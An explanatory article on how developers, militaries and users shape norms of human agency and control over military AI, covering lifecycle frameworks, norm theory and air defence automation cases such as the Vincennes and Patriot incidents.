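# How the practices of developers, militaries and users shape norms of human agency in military AI

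## What human agency, norms and the AI lifecycle mean

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, suggest targets and, in some weapons, find and strike targets. Since the mid-2010s governments have debated what part people must keep in those decisions, and they largely agree on the general principle. In 2019 a United Nations group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons adopted guiding principles that refer to the quality of "human-machine interaction". The 2023 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, in The Hague, produced a call for human oversight. In the same year the United States issued a political declaration under which senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of military AI. Ingvild Bode, a scholar of international relations at the University of Southern Denmark, reviews these texts in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications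 of AI* (2025). Bode counts human control as a recognised principle of governance but finds its content unclear.

A commander might study a proposed target for an hour, ask for fresh drone footage and consult a lawyer. The operator of an air defence system, according to Bode, often has only a couple of seconds to decide whether to authorise fire. Both satisfy a principle that requires a human decision, but they do not exercise the same judgement. The governments that endorse the principle have not settled how far it covers decisions made as quickly as the operator's.

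### Norms, written and unwritten

A norm is a shared expectation about what conduct is appropriate. Bode sorts international norms into legal and social ones. Her legal norms range from binding treaties to voluntary commitments such as political declarations. This is a broad use of "legal", since a state that ignores such a declaration breaks no law. Social norms are understandings of appropriateness that are often implicit and unwritten, and that people seldom discuss in public. A regulation requiring an operator to approve every engagement is a written norm. If the crew also expect a competent operator to approve within three seconds unless something looks odd, that expectation is a social norm, and it may influence what the operator does more than the regulation does.

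The commitment to human control appears in public documents, but the standard for how much control is enough may exist only as an unwritten expectation. Bode argues that patterns of use going back to at least the 1960s have already set that standard. This argument depends on a theory of how norms grow out of practice.

*Map of Practices* (Nadibaidze, 2025) defines an activity as a single performance of an action, and a practice as an organised and patterned set of activities. An officer who checks a target against a second source performs an activity, but the check becomes a practice when a unit teaches it to every newcomer and thinks less of anyone who skips it. Frequency alone does not make something a norm. An operator may approve targets in seconds every night and still think it wrong, or a regrettable result of understaffing.

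### Human agency in front of one target

The definition of human agency that recurs in this literature comes from AutoPractices, a project that Bode led with funding from the European Research Council. Its team consulted 49 lawyers, soldiers, engineers and other specialists and published the result as a toolkit, *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026). The toolkit defines human agency as the capacity to understand and reasonably foresee what a system does and its effects in the relevant context, to deliberate and decide on suitable action in time, and to act in a way that can affect the use of the system.

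Suppose software has combined phone intercepts, drone video and vehicle movements, and marked a house on an intelligence officer's screen as a probable command post. To understand this assessment, the officer needs to know which of those data produced it and how often the software mistakes an ordinary busy house for a command post. The officer also needs to know where the training data came from, because a model trained mainly on data from one region may fail in another. Finally, the officer must know enough about the street, including who else is likely to be in the house, to foresee what a strike would do there.

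Deliberation requires time, information and attention. The officer has to be able to compare the mark with another source and consider waiting, and still be alert enough in the tenth hour of a shift to do either properly. Because the definition includes the words "in time", an officer who decides carefully but too late has not met it either.

The officer's decision must also have an effect. If the officer rejects the house and a colleague approves it ten minutes later from the same screen, the officer's careful thought has made no difference. The same is true if the officer can reject a single target but cannot report that the software keeps marking houses of this kind, or have the software switched off.

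All three parts are necessary, so an officer who lacks any one of them lacks agency in the project's sense, whatever their formal role. Bode (2026), in notes for a UN meeting in Geneva, calls this "nominal human control", in which people appear to perform important legal, safety and ethical functions but lack the time, information or cognitive capacity to perform them. Such a person may have full formal power to stop the strike but lack a basis for using it.

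The definition does not settle the puzzle about the hour and the two seconds. It puts no numbers on "reasonably", "suitable" and "timely", and the answer depends on context. A couple of seconds might be enough for a ship's crew who know their system well and face a missile over empty sea, but it would hardly be enough for the house. The definition does give an inspector a set of separate questions to ask about a real control room, which is more than the phrase "human control" alone provides.

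The AutoPractices Project also assumes that people exercise agency with humane intentions, in keeping with international humanitarian law, the body of law that governs conduct in war. More agency, in the ordinary sense of the word, makes lawful conduct possible but does not guarantee it, because a commander can understand a system perfectly, take time to deliberate and still order an attack on civilians.

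### Why some researchers moved from control to agency

Human control, the older and narrower term, means a person's ability to direct or stop a system's use of force. Diplomats often add the word "meaningful". Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, explains the change of vocabulary. Early in the debate, almost everyone spoke of control and applied the term chiefly to the last stage of targeting, when force is released. That focus drew attention away from earlier work, such as preparing data, which determines what a person sees at the last stage.

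Her other reason is that "control" suggests a person acting on a machine, when influence also runs the other way. An officer who reads a ranked list of targets has already handed over part of the thinking, because the software has selected what deserves attention. Bode calls the result "distributed agency", a capacity to decide that arises from the interaction between person and machine and cannot be understood by looking at either alone. She contrasts it with American and British military writing, which tends to treat AI as a tool under human direction and to divide work between people and machines according to what each does best. She objects that such a division can create new weaknesses. For instance, people are poor at staying vigilant over a machine that rarely requires intervention.

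The term "human agency" adds less than it might seem. Other researchers had already extended "control" to the whole life of a system, as Bode acknowledges, so one could keep that term in its wider sense. Diplomats have kept it in the 2026 draft text in the Geneva negotiations, which provides for measures to implement "human judgment and control". Bode reads those measures as an attempt to stop control from becoming nominal, but concedes that the text does not say so explicitly. The toolkit calls human agency a recognised governance principle, but the principle governments have put in writing is mostly control, judgement or oversight.

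The meaning of "agency" has also been less stable. In January 2025 Bode borrowed an anthropologist's definition, "the socioculturally mediated capacity to act", but by June 2026 she described agency as an intentional capacity to take actions and affect outcomes. The three-part definition is the most useful because it is the most specific.

Agency and control do not always go together in practice. A legal adviser who can argue against a strike but cannot forbid it has some agency but no control. If an exhausted operator has a working stop button but does not know what the system is tracking, the operator has control in the narrow sense but very little agency.

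### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and diplomats often describe the human role by its place in a decision "loop". With a human in the loop, the system cannot use force until a person authorises it, either by considering a specific target or by choosing from a list. A human on the loop supervises a system that can detect targets and fire on them by itself. The person may have only a short time to veto an attack. With the human out of the loop, or "off" it, the system finds, tracks and attacks targets without human involvement or oversight.

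These labels describe how people operate a machine more than the machine itself. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had used the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, to attack militias without human supervision. The manufacturer, STM, replied that an operator performs every mission in full. But Bode found that STM had earlier advertised both autonomous and manual modes. The same drone could therefore fit more than one label, and outsiders have little way of knowing which mode a soldier selected.

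An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention, though no definition is universally agreed. Bode applies the term to systems that run off the loop. The International Committee of the Red Cross uses it more broadly for weapons that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. Under that wording, a naval gun that fires unless someone objects seems to count as autonomous whenever nobody objects. There are also mixed cases, such as the Ukrainian loitering munitions that press reports from 2023 and 2024 described as using force without human approval in the final stage of an attack. Loitering munitions are expendable aircraft that circle an area before diving onto a target.

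An AI decision-support system is software, like the program that marked the house, that analyses data, proposes targets or suggests courses of action to people who formally take the decision. Decision-support systems date from the 1970s, when designers built them around intricate decision trees (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026, *Stop Saying "AI"*). Developers now train many of them on data instead. Some only process intelligence. MetaConstellation, from the American company Palantir, combines feeds from satellites, radar, acoustic sensors and social media, and uses machine learning to pick out vehicles or buildings. Other systems also nominate targets.

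Wood and colleagues object to the phrase "military AI" because a criticism of one type of system may not apply to another, and questions of agency support their objection. With decision-support software, a person makes the decision by definition, so the loop labels cannot distinguish careful use from careless use. The concern is whether that person understands the proposal and has time to weigh it. With an autonomous weapon, most of the deliberation has to happen before activation, and the concern is whether the commander can foresee what the weapon will encounter and can call it back. A commander who confines such a weapon to an hour and an empty stretch of sea may have more agency over the outcome than an officer who clicks through a long list of houses, even though the loop labels would rank the officer higher.

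### The nine stages of the AI lifecycle

Earlier decisions shape both the commander's limits on time and place and the officer's screen. Bode, Nadibaidze and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems* that people must build in human agency from before development through to the review after use, and cannot secure it at the final stage of targeting alone.

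The AI lifecycle is that whole span, from the decision to build a system to its retirement. AutoPractices adopted the lifecycle model in *A Framework for Human Decision-Making through the Lifecycle* (2024), a white paper from a research group at the standards body of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). Nadibaidze calls it the most comprehensive lifecycle framework made for military conditions, though this is not quite an independent opinion, since Bode co-chaired the IEEE group. The model has nine stages. The middle column below follows the AutoPractices toolkit, which added the main actors at each stage, and the last column returns to the example of the officer and the house.

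| Stage | Who mainly acts | A decision that reaches the officer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Before system development | Political and strategic decision-makers | Whether software may propose houses as targets at all, and where |
| 2. Research and development | Designers, researchers, developers | Whether the screen shows the data behind each mark |
| 3. Procurement and acquisition | Military procurement officials | Whether the product they buy respects the limits set at the start |
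| 4. Testing, evaluation, verification and validation | Systems engineers, computer scientists, legal and ethical advisers | Whether to test how well officers understand the output, as well as how well the software works |
| 5. Education, training and human-system integration | Officials who design military training, and those who deliver it | Whether officers practise challenging the software |
| 6. Political and strategic considerations | Political and strategic decision-makers, military officials | Whether AI suits this task in this conflict |
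| 7. Operational-level command and control, and 8. Tactical employment | Commanders at various levels, operators and other users | How fast the unit works, how many people review a target, and whether to approve this one |
| 9. Review, reuse or retirement | Commanders with experience of earlier deployments | Whether to keep, change or withdraw the software |

The lifecycle has no separate stage for integrators, the firms and military units that fit new software into existing networks. Their work would fall mainly between development and training. It matters because militaries often connect AI systems to one another, and an error in one can pass to the next.

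By the time the mark appears on the screen, then, other people have determined much of what the officer can know and do. The AutoPractices Project observes that, for the same reason, commanders and senior leaders may also think they have more agency than they do. Its definition therefore covers people at every stage, although some of the specialists it consulted said the wording seems to focus on the moment of use.

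The numbering suggests a sequence, and only part of the model is one. The IEEE group notes that some stages must follow others while many overlap, and it lists five activities that continue throughout:

- evaluation of legal, ethical and policy concerns
- responsibility, accountability and the transfer of knowledge
- training and human-system integration
- testing, monitoring, updates and maintenance
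- risk assessment

Training and testing therefore appear twice, as stages and as permanent tasks.

Specialists also disagree about what a lifecycle is. *Bridging Understandings of the Military AI Lifecycle*, an essay by Dorsey, Assaad and colleagues for the UN consultations of June 2026, reports that engineers usually mean a linear series of phases that brings a system into operation, even if some work within a phase is cyclical. Lawyers, ethicists and political scientists often mean a recursive process in which technology, institutions, rules and professional habits keep altering one another. The engineers' definition makes it possible to attach a safeguard to each phase and make someone answerable for it, but without real oversight a framework of stages can turn into a checklist. The recursive definition captures problems that belong to no single phase, but makes it harder to say who should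 have acted, and when. Dorsey and colleagues want to keep both definitions and link them through documentation from the planning phase onwards.

The recursive reading is more accurate for software that continues to learn. A specialist told the AutoPractices Project about "tiny AI lifecycles" at the point of use, where a system collects new data and developers retrain the model on it. If that data includes which houses the officers approved, a unit's habit of quick approval becomes part of the next version of the software.

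## How practices turn into norms

A habit such as approving targets quickly becomes a norm only when people expect it of one another and think it at least acceptable. Scholars of international relations disagree about how such expectations arise among states. In the older and better-known account, somebody has to argue for them. Bode and Hendrik Huelss hold that they can also develop from repeated conduct that nobody has publicly defended.

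### The norm life cycle

In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) set out the older account, in which norms have a life cycle of three stages. A norm emerges when "norm entrepreneurs", people with strong views about proper conduct, persuade some governments to adopt it, usually through an organisation that gives them access to officials and the press. It then cascades as other governments copy the early adopters because they want to seem legitimate, to belong, or to think well of themselves. Finally, people internalise the norm and stop debating it.

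One of their examples is the protection of medics and the wounded in war. Henry Dunant, a Swiss businessman, was transformed by his experience at the battle of Solferino in 1859. He helped found what became the Red Cross and promoted the first Geneva Convention. Few people today would question whether medics deserve protection, but Dunant and his colleagues had to win over commanders who regarded captured medical staff as spoils of war.

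A tipping point separates a norm's emergence from its cascade. Campaigners for women's suffrage met at Seneca Falls, New York, in 1848, but it took until 1930 for twenty states to adopt it. About 48 more did so in the next twenty years, many without any domestic pressure. Support for a ban on anti-personnel landmines grew from about 60 states in May 1997 to more than 120 that December. In both cases, adoption sped up once roughly a third of all states had joined. Finnemore and Sikkink offer the one-third figure as a tentative pattern and acknowledge that nobody has explained why norms tip when they do. They add that some states matter more than others. France and Britain produced landmines, so their support for the ban carried more weight than that of a country that had never owned any.

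Amitav Acharya, in *How Ideas Spread* (2004), objected that this account makes the states that receive norms too passive. He found that local leaders in Southeast Asia reshaped foreign norms to fit their existing beliefs and resisted norms they could not make fit. An armed force that accepts "human oversight" may therefore interpret it in a way its promoters never intended. Where officers prize deference to command, for instance, oversight could come to mean obtaining a senior officer's signature.

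Antje Wiener argues that people keep disputing what a norm means long after they have accepted it. She also sorts norms by how general they are. Fundamental norms, such as human rights, are the broadest and attract the most ethical dispute, followed by organising principles and then standardised procedures, which are specific and attract little. A commitment to human control would be close to a fundamental norm, and a checklist for approving a strike would be a standardised procedure.

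In each of these accounts, people mostly put a norm into words and argue about it.

### A tipping point in numbers

A lot can depend on one participant, as an invented example shows. The example is adapted from a puzzle about riots that the sociologist Mark Granovetter published in 1978.

Suppose that ten militaries are considering the same practice, such as letting one operator approve targets from a software-generated list without a second reviewer. Each military has a threshold, which is the number of others that must adopt the practice before it will. The thresholds run from 0 to 9. The military with threshold 0 adopts the practice without waiting for the others. That is enough for the military with threshold 1 to adopt it, those two are enough for the military with threshold 2, and so on until all ten have adopted it.

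If the second military's threshold rises from 1 to 2 and the others stay the same, the first military still adopts the practice. No other military follows, because two of them now require two adopters and the rest require more.

The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6. An observer who knew only the outcomes would probably say that the militaries liked the practice in the first case and disliked it in the second, although nine of the ten have the same attitude in both. The process can restart if an ally or a supplier persuades one of the two waiting militaries to adopt. The count then reaches two, the other follows, and then all the rest do.

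The example gives every military equal weight, but in reality some carry more weight than others. It also counts only adoption, and ten militaries could adopt a practice without sharing a norm. A military might copy its neighbours because it fears falling behind them, even if it thinks the practice is reckless.

### Norms that nobody argues for

Bode and Huelss (2018) propose an alternative in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* because they think researchers start studying norms too late. Governments comprehensively restricted chemical and nuclear weapons only after armed forces had used them in the world wars. Scholars have studied the public arguments that followed, but have said much less about how particular ways of using the weapons came to seem appropriate before then.

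Bode and Huelss also criticise researchers for concentrating on fundamental norms and neglecting procedural norms. A procedural norm is a standard of what is appropriate inside an organisation, such as efficiency, obedience to orders or defeating the enemy. It concerns whether an action suits its function, while a fundamental norm concerns whether the action is morally right. In Wiener's scheme, procedures put the broader norms into effect. Bode and Huelss think procedures can also come to determine what the broader norms mean. Because procedures attract little ethical dispute, that meaning can change considerably before anyone objects.

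Bode and Huelss's main example in 2018 was the American use of armed drones against terrorist suspects. Drones were expected to strike precisely and kept American troops out of danger, so they met standards of military efficiency. The strikes became routine, and in a 2013 poll 75 per cent of American voters approved of drone strikes on people and other targets deemed a threat to the country. Bode and Huelss conclude that the programme set precedents that other states can now exploit.

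The drone case, however, supports only part of the theory. It suggests that a convenient way of using force can become acceptable without a new treaty. But American officials publicly defended the strikes as self-defence. In *Contesting Use of Force Norms Through Technological Practices*, Bode (2023) describes the practices behind targeted killing as largely deliberative, meaning that governments considered and argued for them. She presents human control over weapons as the case where norms develop without open debate.

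### From repetition to principle

Bode (2023) made the argument about human control in *Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity*. It has four steps, which an imaginary defensive weapon can illustrate.

The process starts with repeated conduct away from public view. Engineers, instructors and crews settle in factories, on training ranges and in control rooms how people will work with the weapon. Suppose the engineers give the operator ten seconds to veto an attack. Instructors find that crews perform better in exercises if they decide within three, and train them to do so. Nobody announces a policy on human control, and perhaps nobody thinks of the matter in those terms.

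Over the years, new crews arrive who have never known another arrangement, and they regard three seconds as the normal time for the decision.

The practice then comes to be seen as appropriate, and commanders start to judge people by it. They regard an operator who decides in three seconds as competent and one who needs nine as slow. This standard is functional, since quick decisions keep the ship or the base safe, and no one has to believe that they are morally better than slower ones.

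The last step begins when governments debate the subject in public and agree on a vague principle. An American defence directive of 2012, for example, requires designs that leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" when a weapon uses force, but does not say which levels are appropriate. Officials who have to interpret such a phrase can use what their own forces already do as a guide. Bode argues that existing practice thus defines the principle as a reduced human role that people see as both normal and appropriate.

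Public debate could interrupt this process if delegates examined existing weapons closely. Bode studied the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons and found that participants ignored existing practice, distanced themselves from it or acknowledged it with approval, but did not scrutinise it. A British definition from 2017 shows how distancing might work. It reserves the word "autonomous" for systems that can understand "higher-level intent and direction". Bode and Huelss remark that this arguably defines away the problems of near-term weapons. If no weapon in service counts as autonomous, a debate about autonomous weapons need not cover how crews operate the weapons they already have.

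### Normality and normativity

Bode uses separate terms for the second and third steps, which are easy to confuse. Normality is what people find usual because they and others have done it many times. Normativity concerns what people think ought to happen. Commuters find traffic jams normal, but no one thinks that a good driver ought to sit in one. But on a road where most drivers slightly exceed the speed limit, some will come to see the usual speed as the proper one and regard a driver who obeys the limit as a nuisance.

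Bode thinks that what is usual and what is proper overlap in military practice. People repeat what works, so efficient conduct becomes usual, and in an organisation that values efficiency it also becomes what a good member does. In the article on human control, she often joins the terms for the two with a slash. This is a little too convenient, because the theory most needs evidence that usual conduct becomes proper, and the combined term makes it easy to assume this after showing only that the conduct is usual.

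Practices are most likely to turn into norms during training. Sociologists use the term "community of practice" for a group of people who do the same work, learn it from one another and come to share a sense of what doing it well means. A new operator first watches, then handles easy cases under a senior colleague's supervision. While learning the technique, the operator also learns the group's standards, including which mistakes people laugh about and which they do not forgive. Such a community can extend across units and countries, because a manufacturer's engineers may train crews from several states on the same equipment.

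Some people who otherwise favour studying practices criticise this idea. Max Lesch, of the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt, argues that work on communities of practice still has a "structural bias" and can give too little weight to members who dispute what the group has taught them. For example, an operator who has learned to decide in three seconds may still argue, after an operation goes badly, that three seconds is too short.

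### Objections and replies

The simplest objection is that people can do something constantly without thinking it right. Finnemore and Sikkink say that a quality of "oughtness" sets norms apart from other rules. They quote the political scientist James Fearon, who describes a social norm as a claim that good people do, or do not do, a certain thing in certain situations. The crews in the example may all decide in three seconds because they face the same missile, which arrives in ten, and not because they think it right to decide that quickly.

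Bode accepts that not every practice creates or changes a norm. In 2023 she called it "an open, empirical question" whether contested practices fully enter the body of shared expectations among states. She suggests that a practice carries more weight when many actors perform it, and that its weight also depends on who they are. But these criteria measure how widespread a practice is and how powerful its users are, not whether anyone approves of it. Bode is much firmer in her policy note of May 2025, where she writes that patterns of use "define the substance of the human control norm". This claim needs evidence of approval, which repetition alone cannot provide.

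The theory's broad definition of a norm adds to the problem. *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control*, an essay on the website E-International Relations that builds on the 2018 article, says that it "loosely" defines norms as standards of appropriate action. If efficiency is one kind of appropriateness, almost any routine that works could count as a norm. A defender of the theory can reply that armed forces do praise people for efficiency and blame them for inefficiency, and that a hesitant trainee may fail a course. That is a good reply, but it relies on the penalty for hesitating and would hold even if the practice were rare.

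Military efficiency does not always favour a smaller human role. Bode and Huelss acknowledge that armed forces are organised around control and dislike giving it up. The United States cancelled several autonomous weapon programmes after spending heavily on them, and one American analyst wrote in 2007 of "a cultural disinclination to turn attack decisions over to software algorithms". Bode and Huelss still expect the pressure towards autonomy to prevail, because a military that sees a rival gain an advantage will want to keep up. That outcome does not necessarily follow from their theory, since a practice of careful checking would become a norm through the same steps.

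Another objection is that norms can survive violations. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that the United States felt obliged to explain why it was keeping landmines in South Korea, which it would not have needed to do if the emerging norm against them had no force. The written rules on submarine warfare also outlasted wholesale violation in the Second World War. When STM answered the UN panel's report on the Kargu-2 drone by insisting that an operator performs every mission, it too treated human control as something a respectable manufacturer must claim. So evidence that operators have little real control does not by itself show that the norm of human control has weakened.

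Bode's theory can accommodate this, because she claims that states can keep the principle's wording while expecting less of the person. STM could affirm that an operator stays in the loop and mean only that somebody presses a button. This weakening is harder to detect than open violation, since everyone involved can truthfully say that a human took the decision.

The most serious objection to inferring norms from practices is circularity. A researcher who sees crews deciding in three seconds might infer an unspoken norm of quick decision, then cite that norm to explain their speed, which adds nothing to the observation. Finnemore and Sikkink try to avoid this by identifying a norm separately from the conduct it is supposed to explain, chiefly through what people say when they justify themselves or criticise others. Bode and Huelss reject the idea that norms exist independently of behaviour,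 and so lose some of that protection. The problem is worse for unspoken norms because, by Finnemore and Sikkink's own account, people rarely discuss a norm they have fully internalised. Silence in a control room is therefore consistent with either a very strong norm or none.

In their 2022 book, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Norms*, Bode and Huelss argue, mainly from the case of air defence, that human control has gradually declined without anyone questioning the change. A reviewer in Strategic Studies Quarterly, a US Air Force journal, objected that the book's five examples of failure ignore far more numerous successes. The reviewer also argued that the public and its lawyers had had ample opportunity to expose any decline, and called the claim that nobody had questioned it hyperbolic. The successes are relevant to whether the systems work, but less relevant to whether a norm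 has changed, because crews and commanders would more easily accept a smaller role beside a machine that usually succeeds. The reviewer takes the lack of protest as a reason to doubt the decline, while Bode and Huelss take it as a sign that the decline went unquestioned. Choosing between these readings requires knowing whether potential critics understood what the crews were doing.

Another difficulty is that Bode's conclusion concerns an international norm, which several states would have to share. If crews settle their standards out of sight, it is not obvious how crews elsewhere could come to share them. The best answer is that military professionals can often see conduct that is hidden from the public, because they buy the same equipment, attend the same courses and exercise together. The theory therefore depends on such contact, and a habit shared by militaries that have no contact with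 one another would be poor evidence for it.

### Judgement instead of repetition

Gadinger and Niemann (2025), in *Normativity in practice*, avoid the problem of frequency. They agree with the critics that regular performance does not make a practice normative. In their view, scholars who treat practices mainly as routines have a "conservative bias", a phrase they take from another theorist, and so overlook how often people dispute what they are doing. They argue that a practice is normative because participants judge it in particular situations, using learned standards that are only ever partly stable and that participants may disagree about.

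In the case of the weapon crew, a researcher would then pay less attention to the thousand uneventful decisions and more to the argument after a shift, when someone says that a colleague fired too soon or waited too long. Such arguments are something definite to look for. This approach also somewhat weakens Bode's argument, because repetition alone would no longer be enough to create a norm.

This approach is hard to apply to weapons. Gadinger and Niemann define normativity through the judgement of public performances, using protests such as athletes kneeling during the national anthem as examples. Millions of people watched and argued about the athletes, but an operator's decision may be seen by only one commander and recorded in a computer log. Gadinger and Niemann also deny that norms and practices are strictly separate, so their approach offers little help with circularity.

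*Towards a theory of the gap* draws on Nicholas Onuf, who wrote in 1989 that rules "tell us how to carry on" while practices "are the content of carrying on". It says that some practice theorists were too quick to drop rules and norms from their vocabulary. Keeping rules is useful in practice because a researcher who suspects an unspoken one can write it down, for example "a good operator decides within three seconds unless something looks odd", and ask the crew whether they recognise it and what happens to people who break it.

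The two accounts of how norms arise are closer than Bode and Huelss suggest. Finnemore and Sikkink noted in 1998 that repeated behaviour and habit can help to fix a norm after a cascade, and that changes in procedure can lead to "gradual and inadvertent" agreement about what is right. They also wrote that professional training, such as that of soldiers, teaches people to value some things above others. Bode and Huelss go further and argue that a norm can begin this way, with no advocate and no cascade before it.

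### Four signs of a norm

Four signs help to separate a norm from a habit. The table applies them to a unit whose officers usually approve targets within seconds.

| Sign | If quick approval is a norm | If quick approval is only a habit |
|---|---|---|
| People justify departures | An officer who spends ten minutes on a target explains the delay | The officer takes ten minutes and nobody expects an explanation |
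| Others criticise departures | Colleagues call the officer slow or unsuited to the work | Colleagues adjust or do not notice |
| The conduct persists when it is costly | Officers keep approving quickly after mistakes, even when they have time to spare | Officers slow down once the pressure lifts or an error frightens them |
| Newcomers learn it as correct | Instructors mark trainees down for hesitating | Trainees pick it up on the job, and instructors may warn against it |

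Justification and criticism are the most informative signs, because they also show which norm is in force. Two units could have the same approval times but different norms. If the officer who took ten minutes has to explain, the unit expects speed, whereas a unit that asks the one who took three seconds to explain still expects care, even if its members often fall short.

But people justify or criticise conduct mainly when somebody departs from the norm, and where a norm is strongest almost nobody does. What instructors teach is then better evidence of the norm. It is also easier to obtain, since outsiders may be able to see syllabuses and marking schemes but not combat records. A syllabus can still mislead, because it may require a second check that every instructor tells trainees to skip. A researcher therefore also has to ask what earns a good mark.

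When people keep following a practice despite its disadvantages, that is some evidence that they aren't all simply responding to the same pressure. But it suggests a norm only if they could have acted differently. A console with a fixed ten-second timer, for example, will produce quick decisions in quiet periods as well as busy ones, whatever the crew believes.

An international norm would have to produce the same signs in relations between states. If the norm favoured speed, a government whose operators take longer than its allies' might have to explain the delay, or its allies might complain that its checks hold up joint operations. If the allies with the fastest procedures feel they must explain themselves instead, the shared expectation still favours slower, more careful decisions.

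## How design choices fix the role of the human operator

Developers set part of the human operator's role before anyone uses the system, for example by fitting the console with a ten-second timer. They also decide which tasks the machine performs, what appears on the screen, and what happens if the operator does nothing.

That last choice, the default, can matter as much as the operator's skill. Suppose a radar reports a fast object and the operator has ten seconds to respond. With an approval design, the weapon fires only if the operator presses a button, while with a veto design it fires unless the operator presses one. If the operator is too busy to respond in one case in five, the weapon with the approval design fails to fire at a fifth of real missiles. The weapon with the veto design fires on a fifth of the airliners that the software has mistaken for missiles, even if the operator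 makes no mistakes when able to respond. A designer who expects many missiles and few airliners will prefer the veto, but that choice looks much worse if somebody later stations the weapon beside a civil airport, where airliners are common.

### Why designers automated air defence

Armed forces have faced these design choices longest in air defence. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) catalogues the automated features of 28 air defence systems that at least sixty states have operated. In the Second World War, naval gunners still kept enemy aircraft in their crosshairs by hand, although one American gunsight calculated how far ahead of the target to aim. Aiming by hand later proved too slow against supersonic aircraft and guided missiles.

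In 1967 Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with low-flying Soviet anti-ship missiles, and navies worried that their ships could not react in time. The United States developed the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that serves as a ship's last line of defence, and brought it into service in 1980. By 2017 more than twenty states had ordered over 850 in total.

A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 12 kilometres in 40 seconds. If a ship's radar detects it at that distance and the crew take 20 seconds to identify it and agree to fire, half the time before impact has gone. Several short-range systems, including the Dutch Goalkeeper and the Russian Pantsir-S1, reportedly need only about six seconds in automatic mode from detecting a target to engaging it. The missile travels 1.8 kilometres in that time, which leaves the ship a chance to try again if the first attempt fails. The crew's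 delay matters even more if several missiles arrive together.

Designers therefore automated more than the aiming. A modern system's radar detects an object, and its computers calculate the object's speed and path, compare them with known flight routes and friendly signals, and rank the threats. In manual mode an operator authorises the launch, while in automatic mode the operator supervises and the system can fire at anything that fits preset parameters. The American military had begun to remove people from parts of this chain well before the Phalanx. In SAGE, a Cold War network of radars and computers, operators at first ordered the defences to engage, but the Washington think tank CNAS (2021) notes that the network could later send updates directly to the shooters.

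Bode and Watts suggest that the demand for faster reactions became something of a self-fulfilling prophecy. This is hard to accept for a warship under missile attack, because the missile's speed does not depend on the defender's beliefs. Their point is stronger when armed forces use the same systems near airports or against aircraft that a crew could observe for longer.

### From active controller to passive supervisor

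Automation both reduced and changed the operator's work. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who studied air and missile defence for the US Army for more than 35 years, describes this change in crews of the Patriot, the Army's main long-range air defence missile. Operators who had once tracked and selected targets became supervisors of a largely automatic process, with few points at which they could influence it.

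The new role makes it hard to stay aware of the situation. An operator may watch a quiet screen for hours and then have to understand several fast-moving objects at once. A supervisor who has just been called to the screen by an alarm has to work out which aircraft left the civil airport while deciding whether to fire, whereas someone who had identified each aircraft as it appeared would already know.

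Complex software makes supervision harder. The Patriot used more than 3.5 million lines of code to manage an air battle, and engineers cannot test every combination of events that the code might encounter. A supervisor has to know where the software is unreliable in order to question it, which may require more expertise than doing the job by hand. Yet the US Army reduced the training and experience of Patriot crews between the Gulf wars of 1991 and 2003 because it trusted the automatic mode. That trust rested partly on official claims that the Patriot had destroyed 79 per cent of the Scud missiles fired at Saudi Arabia in 1991 and 40 per cent of those fired at Israel. A congressional report later put the overall figure below 9 per cent. Breaking Defense (2017) quotes Hawley's conclusion that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

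Short decision time is the best-known of these problems, but the published figures need careful reading. Six seconds is how fast certain weapons can react in automatic mode. Crews can have longer to decide, and some that shot down the wrong aircraft had a minute or more.

It is also unclear what a required human decision consists of. The British government told Parliament in 2014 that a person must authorise weapons release even with the Phalanx. That could mean approving each engagement or only switching on the automatic mode. In some accounts of the Patriot, a person must make the final launch decision, while in others a battery can open fire by itself once the operator has set it to "ready". Both could be true if setting the battery to "ready" counts as the launch decision.

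### Five mistaken attacks

Bode and Watts examined five cases in which air defence crews shot down an airliner (three cases) or a friendly fighter jet (two cases). Automation played a different part in each.

The earliest case was Iran Air Flight 655, which the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down over the Strait of Hormuz on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that connects radar, computers and missiles. Its crew were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and according to The Cove, an Australian Army website, broad rules of engagement let commanders act on signs of hostile intent. The airliner appeared on the radar at 10:47, and the captain decided to fire at 10:51.

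Crew members told the captain that the aircraft was descending, although Aegis showed it climbing. Aegis had also changed the aircraft's track number, the label the crew used for it, from 4474 to 4131 without the captain's knowledge. The old number now belonged to an American aircraft landing on a carrier. Anyone who asked for the altitude of 4474 would have received the American aircraft's decreasing altitude, which may explain the mistake.

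The crew of the Vincennes, not Aegis, classified the airliner as a fighter and decided to fire. Pentagon investigators found that Aegis had performed as designed, since it could not distinguish types of aircraft and left that judgement to people. Aegis contributed to the mistake by labelling and presenting correct data in a confusing way. A nearby frigate, USS Sides, received the same data but had no Aegis, and its captain concluded that the plane did not behave like a combat aircraft. The comparison does not establish that Aegis caused the difference, because the crew of the Vincennes were also in a gunfight, which could have distorted their judgement with any equipment.

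In the first of the two friendly-fire cases, during the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot battery's software misclassified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The British inquiry found that the classification criteria covered such missiles from all over the world, when they could have been limited to the ones Iraq was known to have. Broad criteria make the software less likely to miss a real missile but more likely to mistake an aircraft for one. The jet also failed to answer the Patriot's electronic request to identify itself as friendly.

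The crew that fired on the Tornado had about one minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the officer who decided to fire was a 22-year-old fresh from training. Although the crew made the decision, nearly everything they knew about the target came from the software that had misidentified it.

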